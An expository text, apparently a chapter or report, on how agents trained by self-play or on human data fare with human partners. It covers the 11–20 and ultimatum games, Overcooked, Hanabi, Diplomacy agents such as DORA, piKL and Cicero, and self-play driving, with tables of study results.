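Arad and Rubinstein also tested two variants with other students. In the cycle version, which 72 students played, a player who asks for 20 wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. The change makes 20 more attractive, and 47% of the students responded by asking for 19. In the costless version, with 53 students, every request below 20 pays a flat 17 plus any bonus, so going a step deeper sacrifices nothing more. The average payoffs, calculated in the same way, are:

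| Version | Best response | One step deeper | Two steps deeper | Equilibrium mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 23.0 (ask for 17) | 22.4 | 16.2 | 20.3 |
| Cycle | 27.4 (ask for 18) | 21.4 | 18.0 | 20.0 |
| Costless | 25.0 (ask for 18) | 21.2 | 18.8 | 20.2 |

In all three versions, reasoning one step too deep still earns more than equilibrium play, but reasoning two steps too deep earns less. An agent that had learned from the basic version to ask for 17 would lose 6 shekels per game in the cycle version, whose rules differ in only one detail.

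A human model can fail more completely when the layout of the game changes. Goeree, Louis and Zhang (2016), in *Noisy Introspection in the "11–20" Game*, put the ten amounts in a row of boxes and paid the bonus to a player whose box was immediately to the left of the other player's. With the amounts in rising order, this is the original game, and the 72 people who played it chose much as the Tel Aviv students had. In another layout, 20 stayed at the right end, but the other amounts ran from 19 on the far left down to 11 beside the 20. The level-k model predicts that people will take as many steps to the left as before, and so request 11, 12 or 13.

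Many people chose 19 instead, nine steps from the starting point. In this layout, the level-1 reply of 11 earned an average of 11 + 20 × 0.27 = 16.4, because 27% of players chose 20, and this was less than the 20 anyone could have for certain. Choosing 19 gives up only one unit for a chance at the bonus, which is reasonable if other people's choices are hard to predict. Goeree and colleagues found that the most accurate models assumed players choose noisily and expect others to do so too. An agent that had learned only how many steps people take would have predicted these choices badly.

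### The same human error in two game trees

In the 11–20 game, one player's bonus does not reduce the other player's payoff. Carroll and colleagues present two game trees, one in which the players' interests are directly opposed and one in which they are identical. In the competitive tree, the agent expects a score of 3, and the human's mistake raises it to 7. In the cooperative tree, the agent goes left rather than right in the hope of 8, but the partner's mistake leaves both with 1.

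The agent scores 4 more than it expected in the first tree and 7 less in the second. These differences measure its surprise, whereas the cost depends on what its other move would have earned with the same human. Suppose, for illustration, that going right in the cooperative tree paid a certain 5. If the partner makes the mistake with probability q, going left earns

8(1 − q) + 1q = 8 − 7q

on average. This beats 5 as long as q is below 3/7, or about 43%. With a partner who errs 30% of the time, the team averages 5.9 instead of 8, but the agent's belief in a perfect partner has cost nothing, because going left is still right. If the partner errs 80% of the time, going left earns 2.4, and the wrong belief costs 2.6. Human errors can therefore lower a team's score without making the agent's model costly. The model becomes costly once the errors are common enough that the agent should have chosen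 a safer plan.

### Refusals in the ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money. If the responder accepts, they split the money as proposed. Otherwise, neither gets anything. A responder who cares only about money accepts any positive amount, so a proposer who expects such a responder offers as little as possible. Güth and Kocher (2013), in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments*, note that this outcome is only one of many Nash equilibria. Any division can be an equilibrium if the responder's strategy is to refuse anything less. Predicting a tiny offer requires the further assumption that the responder would never carry out a refusal that costs them money.

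Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first experiment in 1982, with sums of 4 or 10 German marks. Falk reports in the lecture slides *Experimental and behavioral economics* that the 21 proposers offered 37% on average and that seven of them offered half. When the experimenters repeated the game a week later, the average offer fell to 32%, and responders refused five of the 21 offers. Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen found similar results in a meta-analysis of 37 papers, with an average offer of 40% and a refusal rate of 16%.

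An overall refusal rate says little about what a low offer would earn, because most proposers avoid making one. CORE Econ's *Fair farmers, self-interested students*, a section of an online economics textbook, gives refusal rates for each size of offer among students in the United States and farmers in Kenya. Multiplying what the proposer would keep by the chance of acceptance gives the average payoff from each offer, out of a total of 100:

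| Offer | Refused by students | Payoff with students | Refused by farmers | Payoff with farmers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |
| 10 | 40% | 54 | 100% | 0 |
| 20 | 35% | 52 | 90% | 8 |
| 30 | 15% | 59.5 | 48% | 36.4 |
| 40 | 10% | 54 | 4% | 57.6 |
| 50 | 0% | 50 | 0% | 50 |

The smallest positive offer in this experiment was 10. A proposer who expects responders to care only about money would make that offer and expect to keep 90. With the students, it earns 54, which is slightly more than an equal split and 5.5 less than the best offer, 30. With the farmers, it earns nothing, so the wrong model costs the full 57.6 that the best offer, 40, would have earned. An equal split earns 9.5 less than the best offer with the students and 7.6 less with the farmers.

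A model learned from one group of people can also reduce a proposer's earnings with another. A proposer who has learned from the students to offer 30 earns 36.4 with the farmers, 21.2 less than the best offer would earn. The reverse mistake, offering the students 40 because that is the best offer to the farmers, reduces earnings by only 5.5. According to CORE Econ, people in rural Missouri were even more likely than the Kenyan farmers to refuse low offers, so nationality does not explain the difference between the groups.

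Random error cannot explain these refusals. In the logit model of noisy choice, a player is always more likely to choose the better option, so a responder who cares only about money should refuse a positive offer less than half the time, however noisy the choice. The farmers refused 90% of offers of 20. An agent that treated their refusals as noise would expect an offer of 10 to succeed at least half the time and earn 45 or more, but that offer actually earns nothing. Güth and Kocher likewise conclude that noise, mistakes or confusion cannot explain why people refuse positive offers.

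A preference for fairness can explain it. Suppose a responder's satisfaction with a share s out of 100 is s minus α times the amount by which the proposer gets more:

s − α(100 − 2s).

If the responder refuses, both players get nothing and their satisfaction is zero. With α = 1, accepting is better only if 3s − 100 is positive, so the responder refuses every offer below 33.3. Refusing these offers is a best response given the responder's own preferences, and more time to think would not change the decision.

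Responders also refuse less when refusing is less likely to punish the proposer. CORE Econ describes an experiment in which two responders competed for the same offer, so the proposer could still get paid if one refused. Individual responders refused less often than in the ordinary game, and the average accepted offer fell from 43% to 26%. In *Stakes Matter in Ultimatum Games*, Andersen, Ertaç and colleagues (2011) found that people were less likely to refuse the same percentage when the sums were larger and that refusals approached zero at very high stakes. People evidently weigh fairness against money, so an agent should not assume that refusal rates from small laboratory sums will hold in a large deal.

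Teo (2026), in *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines*, treats systematic departures from the classical prediction, including refusals in the ultimatum game, as signs of limited computation, without separating preferences from cognitive limits in this way. This explanation fits the guessing game, where finding the equilibrium takes several steps of reasoning, but it is less convincing for the ultimatum game, where the responder only has to see that 10 is more than nothing.

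People appear to apply the same standard when the proposer is a machine. Participants in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?* (2026) judged refusing a low offer to be equally appropriate whether the offer came from a language model or a person. These are judgements about what is acceptable, not actual refusals, but they give no reason to think people would be more lenient with an AI proposer.

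### Where the counterpart's errors can hurt

In a two-player zero-sum game, the minimax guarantee protects an equilibrium player from the counterpart's errors, because y\* already holds the agent's payoff as low as possible against x\*. In a common-payoff game the same reasoning runs the other way. There, y\* is a best response for a partner who wants the shared payoff to be high, so

u(x\*, y) ≤ u(x\*, y\*), for every y.

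If the agent keeps to its equilibrium strategy, a partner's departure from y\* can never raise the score and will often lower it.

In mixed-motive games, the other player's departure from equilibrium can raise or lower the agent's payoff. In the basic 11–20 game, the equilibrium mixture earns an average of 20 against a copy of itself. It earns 21.75 against someone who always asks for 17, because it wins the bonus a quarter of the time, but only 18.75 against someone who always asks for 20, because it then wins the bonus a tenth of the time. Both counterparts still average 20, as they would in equilibrium, so the second lowers the agent's payoff without lowering its own. An agent that wanted to be sure of 20 would have to ask for 20 every time. In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy also gives the best available guarantee, but in this game it does not.

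A third player is enough to remove the protection, even if all the payoffs still add up to zero. Suppose one player can either give everyone 0 points or make a foolish choice that loses 1 point for both that player and the agent and gives the third player 2. If that player makes the foolish choice, the agent could not have prevented its loss with any strategy.

Even in a two-player game with opposed interests, only an equilibrium strategy guarantees an agent at least the value of the game. The candidate who always campaigns on the economy, expecting a rival who chooses at random, averages −0.44 in a game whose value is 0.14. Poker programs that best-respond to a slightly wrong model of their opponent run the same risk. An agent that plays an equilibrium strategy avoids that risk. If its model of the opponent is wrong, it can lose only the extra profit it could have made from the opponent's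 mistakes.

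## Self-trained agents with human partners in cooperative games

Carroll and colleagues use two game trees to illustrate how a partner's mistake can ruin a shared score. They also measured the problem in a simplified version of the video game Overcooked. Two cooks share a small kitchen laid out as a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and serve it. Each soup earns the team 20 points. A game lasts 400 time steps, and on each step a cook can move one square, stand still or use whatever is in front of it.

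The researchers designed five kitchens and recorded pairs of online crowdworkers playing in them. They used the recordings to build human models by behaviour cloning, which trains a neural network to predict a person's next action from the current state of the game. They split the recordings in half and trained a separate clone on each half. They used one clone as a training partner and kept the other out of training so that it could stand in for a person in tests.

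The study compared self-trained agents with two other main kinds. A population-trained agent learned in a group of three that all played with one another, and altered copies of the best member replaced the worst. A clone-trained agent learned with the first clone as its partner. In most kitchens it first practised with copies of itself, because agents that started with a competent clone tended to let the clone do all the cooking.

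The self-trained and population-trained agents scored very well with agents of their own kind, but when paired with the held-out clone, they struggled even to match the first clone's score with that partner. The clone-trained agent scored much higher. The researchers then recruited 60 people and paired each with one kind of agent in all five kitchens. The clone-trained agent beat both of the others in three kitchens and roughly matched the better of them in the other two.

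| Kitchen | Main difficulty | Recordings | Clone-trained agent with real people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | Avoiding collisions | 16 | Beat the other agents, and also pairs of people |
| Asymmetric Advantages | Each cook is better placed for different jobs | 17 | Beat both from one starting position, but had learned to leave most of the hard work to its partner from the other |
| Coordination Ring | Both cooks must go round the same way | 16 | Beat the other agents, and also pairs of people |
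| Forced Coordination | Neither cook can finish a soup alone | 12 | Did less well, because the clone was a poor human model |
| Counter Circuit | Passing onions over a counter is faster than carrying them | 15 | Did less well, for the same reason |

The gap was smaller with real people than with the held-out clone, probably because people adapt. In Cramped Room, the self-trained agent always carried its soup out by the same route, even when a person was standing there, and people learned to stay out of its way. The clone did not learn during a game. Adapting mainly helps teams with a self-trained agent, because its habits take more getting used to.

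The result with people is also less secure than the one in simulation. Many participants made no attempt to cook and seemed to be testing what the agent would do if they got in its way. Carroll and colleagues excluded those games. When they are included, the clone-trained agent's advantage over the self-trained one just misses statistical significance (p = 0.06), though its advantage over the population-trained agent remains significant.

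### Perfect partners and private conventions

Some of the failures came from assuming that the partner would play perfectly. Carroll and colleagues also built a planning agent, which works out the best joint plan for both cooks, takes the first step, then replans after seeing what the partner does. In one situation, the best plan is for the person to add an onion to a half-full pot while the agent fetches a finished soup from another. The person goes for a dish instead, evidently meaning to serve that soup. The agent's new plan still assumes that the person will turn round to get the onion, so the agent keeps walking towards its own dishes and both cooks go for the same soup. Replanning after every step does not help, because each new plan assumes a perfect partner from that moment on. The planner also assumed that its partner would move without delay, but people are much slower.

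Other failures came from habits that work well only with a copy of the agent. In Coordination Ring, a self-trained agent usually relied on both players moving in the same direction during any given part of the task. People had no such preference, and the two kept colliding until the person gave way. In Asymmetric Advantages, the self-trained agents used only the top pot, so they waited for soup from it while the person filled the bottom one.

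Conventions do more damage in Hanabi, where players see their partner's cards but not their own and can hint only at a colour or a number. Hu and colleagues examined two agents trained with the same method in separate runs. One hinted a particular colour to tell its partner to discard the first card, but the other took that hint as an instruction to play the second card. The team loses one of its three lives when a player plays a wrong card, so a misunderstanding like this can end the game within a few turns.

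An agent can prepare for slow or careless people by practising with weaker partners. To prepare for people with different conventions, it has to practise with partners who follow other conventions, or avoid relying on arbitrary ones.

### Training with a model of the person

The clone-trained agent deals with both problems to the extent that the clone resembles people. Carroll and colleagues found that the clones were decent predictors of what their participants had done, while the self-trained agents were poor ones. This fits the idea that a wrong model of the partner caused the low scores.

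An imperfect human model can also hurt performance. When the planning agent planned around one clone and then played with the other, it sometimes got stuck in a loop for the rest of the game and scored far less than a planner with the correct model. Yang, Carroll and Dragan (2022), in *Optimal Behavior Prior*, found a similar problem when they trained agents to handle many kitchens, including ones the agents had never seen. In tests with simulated people, agents trained with ordinary clones did worse than self-trained agents.

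The clones had too little data to learn from. A neural network normally starts from random settings, so it has to learn from a few recordings both how to cook and how people's cooking falls short of ideal. Yang and colleagues instead started with a self-trained agent that could already cook in many kitchens and adjusted its network to fit the recordings. This left less to learn, because people are usually closer to playing well than to playing at random. Agents trained with the improved human models often did better than every alternative, including an agent trained by self-play across all the kitchens. In these simulations, practice in many kitchens was therefore not enough to replace human data. The study did not test the agents with real people.

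A clone is more erratic than a self-trained partner, so an agent that trains with it sees more situations. This variety might be why training with a clone helps, and the clone's resemblance to people might not matter. Carroll and colleagues thought this explanation unlikely, partly because population training, which is supposed to make agents robust, had not helped. But agents that learn together tend to end up playing alike, so a population of three offers little variety.

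### Training with many different partners

Strouse, McKee and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data*, showed that enough variety can take the place of human recordings. Their method, Fictitious Co-Play, works as follows:

1. Train 32 agents by self-play in separate runs. Because the runs never meet, they can settle on different habits, such as going clockwise or anticlockwise.
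2. Keep three versions of each agent: one from before training, one from the point where it earned about half its final score, and the finished one.
3. Freeze all 96 versions and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from them.

The frozen partners cannot adjust to the new agent, so it has to learn to adjust to them. Including unfinished versions of the partners in training helped a lot. When paired with a model trained to imitate human play, the new agent delivered 10.6 soups a game, compared with 4.7 for an agent that had trained only with finished partners. With untrained partners, the figures were 8.6 and 1.0. Varying the design of the partners' networks as well, or using far more than 32 training runs, brought no further gain.

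The researchers then had 114 people play 20 one-minute games each, with partners from every training method. They paid 10 cents a dish, and the average bonus was $6.74, or a little over three dishes a game across all partners. Teams with the Fictitious Co-Play agent delivered significantly more dishes than teams with a self-trained, population-trained or clone-trained agent. People also preferred it to each of the others, although the preference over the clone-trained agent was only just significant (p = 0.047).

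The clone-trained agent was at a disadvantage in this comparison. Strouse and colleagues recorded only five games per kitchen, about a third as many as Carroll and colleagues, and used half of them to build the agent's training partner. The experiment shows that training with varied artificial partners works better than training with a human model built from very little data. A human model built from thousands of games might well do better.

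The game records suggest why people got on with the new agent. It used the two pots about equally, as people did, whereas all the other agents strongly favoured one. It also spent more time moving than the other agents, probably because it got stuck behind people less often. One participant wrote that some partners "seemed to know they needed to move around me" while others stayed stuck.

Strouse and colleagues describe the half-trained versions as stand-ins for less skilled partners. *On the Pitfalls of Learning to Cooperate with Self Play Agents* (Biswas, Guan and Kambhampati, 2024) tested that idea in Overcooked and found that a partly trained agent behaves very differently from a person of low skill. The result with 114 people still holds, but it needs another explanation. People spent much of each game standing still. Agents trained with untrained partners encounter this all the time,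 while agents trained only with competent partners seldom do. The unfinished partners may have helped by teaching the agent to carry on when its partner does not do its share, without teaching it anything about how beginners play.

### Other-Play and arbitrary choices

Fictitious Co-Play tries to cover many conventions. Other-Play, the method that Hu and colleagues introduced, stops the agent from forming some of them at all. Where self-play maximizes the shared payoff u(x, y), Other-Play looks for the pair of strategies that maximizes

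the average of u(x, φ(y)) over all φ,

where each φ is a symmetry of the game, meaning a relabelling that changes nothing of substance. Any lever worth 1 point in the lever game can swap places with any other, so a strategy that picks one of them rarely matches its relabelled partner. The lever worth 0.9 has no equivalent and always stays put, so Other-Play picks that one.

In Hanabi the five colours are interchangeable, which gives 120 possible relabellings. During training, the program shuffles the colours separately for each player in every game. A code in which "red" means "play your newest card" then stops working, because the partner may see the same hint as green. The shuffling doesn't change a hint's literal content, since the hint still marks the same cards.

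Pairs of separately trained agents averaged 2.52 points, which rose to 15.32 when Hu and colleagues added Other-Play and to 22.07 when the agents also had to practise predicting whether each of their own cards was playable. This last version is the bot that outscored the self-trained one when playing with the board game club. The two bots played the same 20 decks, each with a different person. The Other-Play bot did better on 15 decks and worse on three, but it still lost all three lives in 45% of its games.

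Before testing an agent with people, researchers often use cross-play as an easy check, pairing the agent with agents from other runs of its training program. An agent that cannot cooperate with these partners is unlikely to cooperate with a stranger. Passing is weaker evidence that it will cooperate with people, because agents from the same program can share conventions that no person knows. The self-trained bot in this experiment averaged 20.99 with partners from runs that differed only in their random starting point, more than twice what it scored with people.

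Other-Play removes only conventions that depend on a symmetry, and the designer has to list the symmetries. Choosing to hint a playable card's number or its colour is as arbitrary as choosing which colour to use, but numbers and colours play different roles in Hanabi, so no relabelling swaps them. In *K-level Reasoning for Zero-Shot Coordination in Hanabi*, Cui, Hu and colleagues (2022) trained an Other-Play agent that nearly always hinted numbers. They also trained a second agent, which they rewarded early in training for hinting colours. Other-Play agents averaged only 4.05 points with this second agent.

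### Building conventions up from random play

The level-k training that failed for Hu and colleagues can work in Hanabi because a hint, unlike a lever, has a literal meaning. Cui and colleagues start with a level-0 player that picks legal moves at random. Its hints carry no hidden message, so a level-1 agent can learn only what they literally reveal about its own cards. A level-2 agent's partner acts on those literal facts, so the level-2 agent benefits from pointing out playable cards. The conventions that develop over further levels come from the rules of the game rather than from an accident of training.

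The earlier attempt trained one level at a time, each with a finished version of the level below. These agents learned the quirks of that one partner. A level-5 agent lost all its lives in 0.4% of games with the level-4 agent it had trained with, but in about 20% of games with level-4 agents from other runs. Cui and colleagues trained all five levels together, so each level practised with a partner that kept changing and played quite randomly at first. This reduced the loss rate with level-4 agents from other runs to 0.6%.

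They also trained a final agent as a best response to all the levels together, with most weight on the top two. To estimate how the agents would do with people, they used a clone of human players built from 208,974 games on the website Board Game Arena.

| Training method | With a copy | With separate runs | With the human clone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k, one level at a time | 16.97 | 17.17 | 13.03 |
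| Cognitive hierarchy, all levels at once | 21.65 | 21.42 | 14.59 |
| Level-k, all levels at once | 22.29 | 22.14 | 15.86 |
| Off-belief learning | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.00 |
| Level-k, all at once, plus a best response | 23.40 | 23.29 | 16.59 |

Off-belief learning, a 2021 method, is closely related to level-k training. Its first level plays on the literal facts of the game, and each later level assumes its partner plays like the level before.

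The cognitive hierarchy did worse than plain level-k here, although it often predicts people's behavior better in one-off laboratory games. Cui and colleagues explain that most of an agent's partners in the hierarchy come from low levels, so they give unreliable hints, and hinting to them achieves little. The laboratory experiments also measured how people play unfamiliar games, while many players on a Hanabi website have probably practiced the game's conventions a lot.

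Other-Play's score of 8.55 with the clone in the table seems inconsistent with its 15.75 in the earlier test with the board game club. Part of the difference may come from the scoring rules. Hu and colleagues let a team that loses its third life keep its points, while Cui and colleagues give that team zero. Under the stricter rule, the 45% of the club's games that ended this way would have scored zero, so the average could not have been higher than 13.75. The people at the club could also adapt to the bot, as the participants in Overcooked did, and a clone adapts much less.

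Cui and colleagues did not test their agents with people. Seow, Heidari and Gonzalez (2025), in *Facilitating Human-AI Coordination through Computational Theory of Mind*, tested a level-2 partner with people in a much simpler task. In each of 90 rounds, a medic and a firefighter each choose one of two rooms in a burning building, and the number of victims they rescue depends on both choices. A level-1 agent learns which rooms lead to more rescues and ignores its partner. A level-2 agent predicts which room a level-1 partner will choose and picks the room that should lead to the most rescues given that choice.

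In simulations, teams with one agent at each level did best. The researchers then hid the partner's choices from 194 people so that nobody could reason beyond level 1, which should have made a level-2 agent the ideal partner. On a scale from 0 to 1, people averaged 0.64 with the level-2 agent and 0.65 with the level-1 agent. A partner programmed to play optimally raised the average to 0.86, so much higher scores were possible.

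The level-2 agent's model had the correct number of reasoning steps for people but misrepresented how they learned from experience. Its built-in model of human learning matched at most 65% of people's choices, compared with about half for random guessing between two rooms. Fitting the model to each person afterwards raised the match to 80%, and the fitted version recovered some of the missing advantage in new simulations. To benefit from this fitting, an agent would have to learn each person's settings before or during the game.

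### Partners that people dislike

People can score well with a partner and still not want to play with it again. Siu, Peña and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi*, had 29 people play three games each with a learned Other-Play bot and with SmartBot, which follows hand-written rules. The scores did not differ significantly, but people preferred SmartBot on nearly every question about trust, teamwork and understanding. According to MIT's *Artificial intelligence is smart, but does it play well with others?*, participants found the learned partner unpredictable and unreliable, and felt negative about it even when the team did well.

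Most of these participants considered themselves experienced, and experienced players may mind unfamiliar conventions more than beginners do. More experienced players scored significantly higher with SmartBot, which uses common human conventions. With the Other-Play bot, the link between experience and score was weaker and not significant. This would make sense if knowing how people play Hanabi helps little with a partner that plays differently.

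Learned partners did better in a much larger experiment, reported in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025). Each of the 241 participants played with two of eight bots, without being told which. Agents trained by off-belief learning received some of the highest ratings for teamwork, above the rule-based bots. Other-Play and SmartBot scored about the same, so the strong preference for SmartBot in 2021 may not hold for people in general.

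The team's score predicted these ratings poorly. When a bot that moved at random was excluded, the correlation between score and rating was 0.20, so the score accounted for about 4% of the variation in ratings. How well a bot played with unrelated bots did not predict its rating at all. The two agents that did best on that measure, Other-Play and Any-Play, both got low ratings from people.

Obvious blunders seem to matter more. Participants could press a button whenever a move struck them as questionable. Of the presses that followed a bot playing a card, 43% were for cards the bot knew it could not play. The researchers also estimate that if a bot discarded cards it knew were playable in one more of every hundred moves, its rating would drop by 9 points out of 35. None of the serious bots did this in more than about half a percent of moves when playing with other bots, so the estimate is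 an extrapolation well beyond the data. Still, it suggests that one baffling move can lose a partner a lot of goodwill.

Neither of these experiments included a human partner for comparison, so they don't show how far even the best-liked bot falls short of one. *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* (2026) describes a Hanabi study in which participants played with another person, a rule-based bot and a learned bot that had trained with the rule-based one. The study aimed to develop better questionnaires about cooperation.

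### Which method works best with people

In tests with human players, off-belief learning currently has the strongest support in Hanabi, and Fictitious Co-Play has the strongest in Overcooked. Success in one game may not carry over to the other. Any-Play, whose training resembles Fictitious Co-Play, was among the low-rated bots in the 2025 Hanabi experiment. An Overcooked agent can watch where its partner is going and step aside, but a Hanabi agent has to understand a hint the first time, and training with many kinds of partner helps less with that.

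*Reinforcement Learning on Human Decision Models for Uniquely Collaborative AI Teammates* (2021) reports that pairs of people on the website Hanab.live average 17 points. With human partners, Other-Play averaged 15.75 and the best rule-based bots about 15. The players and conditions differed between these studies, so a gap of a point or two is weak evidence that one partner is better than another.

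The 2025 experiment may have left out the strongest agents. Siu and colleagues note that agents combining reinforcement learning with records of human play have some of the best reported scores with people, but the experiment could not include them because their developers did not release them. The researchers also see a weakness in such agents, because records of people playing with one another contain few of the odd situations that a bot creates and do not show how a person plays after losing trust in a partner.

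## Games that mix conflict and cooperation: Diplomacy and driving

In Hanabi and Overcooked, both players receive the same score. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for 34 supply centres on a map of Europe, and anyone who controls 18 of them wins. Only one player can win outright, but it is very hard to win without help. On each turn, the players write orders for their armies and fleets in secret and reveal them at the same time. A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit, including another player's. In the no-press version, players cannot send messages, so they have to show their intentions through their moves.

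If nobody reaches 18 centres, each player's score is their squared centre count divided by the sum of all seven players' squared counts. The seven scores always add up to 100%, so players of equal skill average 14.3%.

### Why alliances have several equilibria

Suppose that two allies, A and B, want to take a province from a third player. One has to attack while the other supports, and the support counts only if it matches the attack exactly. The player who moves in gains more than the one who helps. With illustrative payoffs of 2 for the attacker and 1 for the supporter, the game looks like this (A's payoff comes first):

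| | B attacks | B supports |
|---|---|---|
| **A attacks** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| **A supports** | 1, 2 | 0, 0 |

If both players attack, they block each other, and if both support, nobody moves. In one equilibrium A attacks and B supports, and in another they swap roles. In a third, each attacks with probability 2/3, so one attacks while the other supports only 4/9 of the time. Each player then averages 2/3, which is less than even the supporter earns in the other two equilibria.

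The allies therefore do better with fixed roles, but the rules don't determine who attacks, and each would rather be the attacker. An agent that learned in self-play to attack from A's position will earn 0 with a human ally who also attacks. Supporting would have earned 1, so the agent loses 1 by having the wrong model. The same problem arises when allies must agree on which region to attack.

### DORA with two players and with seven

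In 2021, Bakhtin and colleagues trained an agent, DORA, to play no-press Diplomacy from scratch. A player often has more than 10²⁰ possible combinations of orders, too many to compare. On each turn, a neural network proposes a short list of combinations for every player, and DORA looks for better ones by changing the orders of units that are close together. It then computes an approximate equilibrium among the listed options, using a second network to estimate how good the resulting positions are. Both networks learn from the result.

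The researchers first tested DORA in a two-player variant, France against Austria, which is zero-sum and so has no alliances. Top human players could practise against it as much as they liked before the scored games. DORA's average score over 26 games was 87%, or 78% after a statistical correction for luck. However, programs trained specifically to beat DORA could do so most of the time.

For the seven-player game, the opponents were programs trained on records of human games. SearchBot, one of the strongest, uses what it learned from people to look one turn ahead. The researchers also trained a human-started agent, which began with networks trained on human games, improved by self-play and kept using the human-trained network to propose orders during training. Each test put one agent at a table with six copies of another:

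| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a separate run | 7.5% |
| DORA from the separate run | DORA | 3.2% |
| Human-started agent | SearchBot | 36.3% |
| Human-started agent | DORA | 3.2% |
| DORA | Human-started agent | 2.2% |

A lone DORA among six SearchBots did badly, and so did a lone SearchBot among six DORAs, as one would expect if each group had settled on its own equilibrium. A difference in strength would not explain both results, since the lone SearchBot should have done well if DORA were weaker, and the lone DORA should have scored above 14.3% if it were stronger. The separate runs of DORA also support the equilibrium explanation. Human irrationality cannot account for their low scores with each other, because the same program trained both agents and neither had seen any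 human data.

Six copies of an agent share every habit, which gives them an advantage that six human players lack. In 2022, Bakhtin and colleagues tested DORA in 50 games, each with six human players. Its average score was 13%, and it ranked 32nd of the 43 participants who played at least five games. DORA could beat top players one on one, but it was only about average in these games, where the players ranged from beginners to experts.

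Three Diplomacy experts reviewed some of these games without knowing which agent had played. One wrote that DORA "seems to misjudge what humans are likely to do" and did not allow for vindictiveness. When it played Turkey, it repeatedly played as if Russia would not attack. Another noted that DORA attacked too many players at once without allowing for how this would turn them against it.

### Staying close to human play

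Starting from human data before self-play is not enough to solve this problem. In games against a varied group of mostly human-like programs, an agent trained this way scored 15%, hardly better than DORA's 13%. Its play moved away from human play as training continued, so the agent needs something that keeps it close to human play throughout.

The method piKL, which Jacob and colleagues introduced in 2022, provides this by adding a penalty to the payoff. It starts with a human model built by behaviour cloning. Let τ(a) be the probability that this model gives to action a, and let Q(a) be the action's average payoff given what the other players are likely to do. The agent chooses its own probabilities π(a) to maximise

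Σ π(a) Q(a) − λ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / τ(a)].

The first sum is the expected payoff. The second is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the agent's choices are from the human model's and is zero when the two are identical. The parameter λ (lambda) sets how heavily this divergence is penalized.

Because the probabilities must add up to 1, the best choice makes Q(a) − λ log[π(a) / τ(a)] the same for every action. Solving for π(a) gives

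π(a) = τ(a) exp(Q(a)/λ) / Σ τ(b) exp(Q(b)/λ).

If the human model considered all actions equally likely, this would be the logit formula for noisy choice, with β = 1/λ. With a trained human model, the agent starts from what people usually do and shifts towards actions that pay more. For three possible actions, the results might be:

| | Usual move | Less common move | Rare move |
|---|---|---|---|
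| Payoff | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| Human model (λ very large) | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| λ = 0.1 | 58% | 40% | 2% |
| λ = 0.01 | 0.3% | 16% | 83% |
| λ = 0.001 | about 0% | about 0% | about 100% |

When λ is very large, the agent copies the human model, including its mistakes. As λ approaches zero, it best-responds to what it expects the other players to do. If it expects them to choose the same way, also without a penalty, it again searches for an equilibrium without human guidance.

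Between these limits, the penalty helps select an equilibrium. When two actions are equally valuable, the agent uses them in the same proportion as people do. In the alliance game, if people in A's position nearly always attack, the calculation starts from the assumption that A will attack. That makes supporting more valuable for B, so B becomes more likely to support, which makes attacking more valuable for A.

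No single λ describes every player, because experts make fewer serious mistakes than beginners, and the same person may play one position carefully and another by habit. Bakhtin and colleagues therefore draw each player's λ from a distribution, so that the agent prepares for some players who follow the human model closely and others who play almost optimally. The distribution also allows for unusual actions better than a single value would. The agent itself plays with a low λ, 0.0001 in most turns of a real game, and assumes that the other players' values are equally likely to be 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1.

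### Tournaments with people

Bakhtin and colleagues trained two agents in this way, Diplodocus-High and Diplodocus-Low, using different λ values. They entered both in a tournament of 200 games, along with DORA and BRBot, an agent trained to best-respond to the human model. Each game had one program and six people, drawn from 62 participants. The people knew that one player was a program but not which one, and they received hourly pay to give them less reason to collude.

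| Agent | Use of human data | Average score | Rank of 43 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Penalty for leaving the human model | 27% | 1 |
| Diplodocus-Low | Penalty for leaving the human model | 26% | 3 |
| BRBot | Best response to the human model | 23% | 6 |
| DORA | None | 13% | 32 |

Each average has a standard error of 3 or 4 percentage points. Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between Diplodocus-High and DORA, but it could explain the gap between Diplodocus-High and BRBot. The tournament therefore gives good evidence that human data helps, but only weak evidence that piKL uses it better than a plain best response does. The difference was clearer in tests against other programs, where the Diplodocus agents scored 28% and 29% and BRBot scored 18%. Bakhtin and colleagues suggest that BRBot had adapted too closely to the human model's flaws, such as blunders that people seldom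 make.

Cicero, which Meta presented in *Science* in 2022, played the full game of Diplomacy, including the conversation between players. It planned its moves with a version of piKL and negotiated in English using a language model trained on messages from human games. In 40 games in an anonymous online league, it scored more than twice the human players' average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game. Cicero relied on human data for both moves and messages, so its success does not show what self-play alone can achieve.

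### Self-play on the road

Driving is also a mixed-motive game. Drivers have their own destinations and would rather not wait, but nobody wants a crash. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that self-play can produce good drivers, and therefore that it doesn't always fail when an agent has to coordinate with people. The team trained a driving agent without any recordings of people, using a simulator called Gigaflow. The agent controlled all the cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and covered 1.6 billion km in under ten days on one machine with eight graphics processors.

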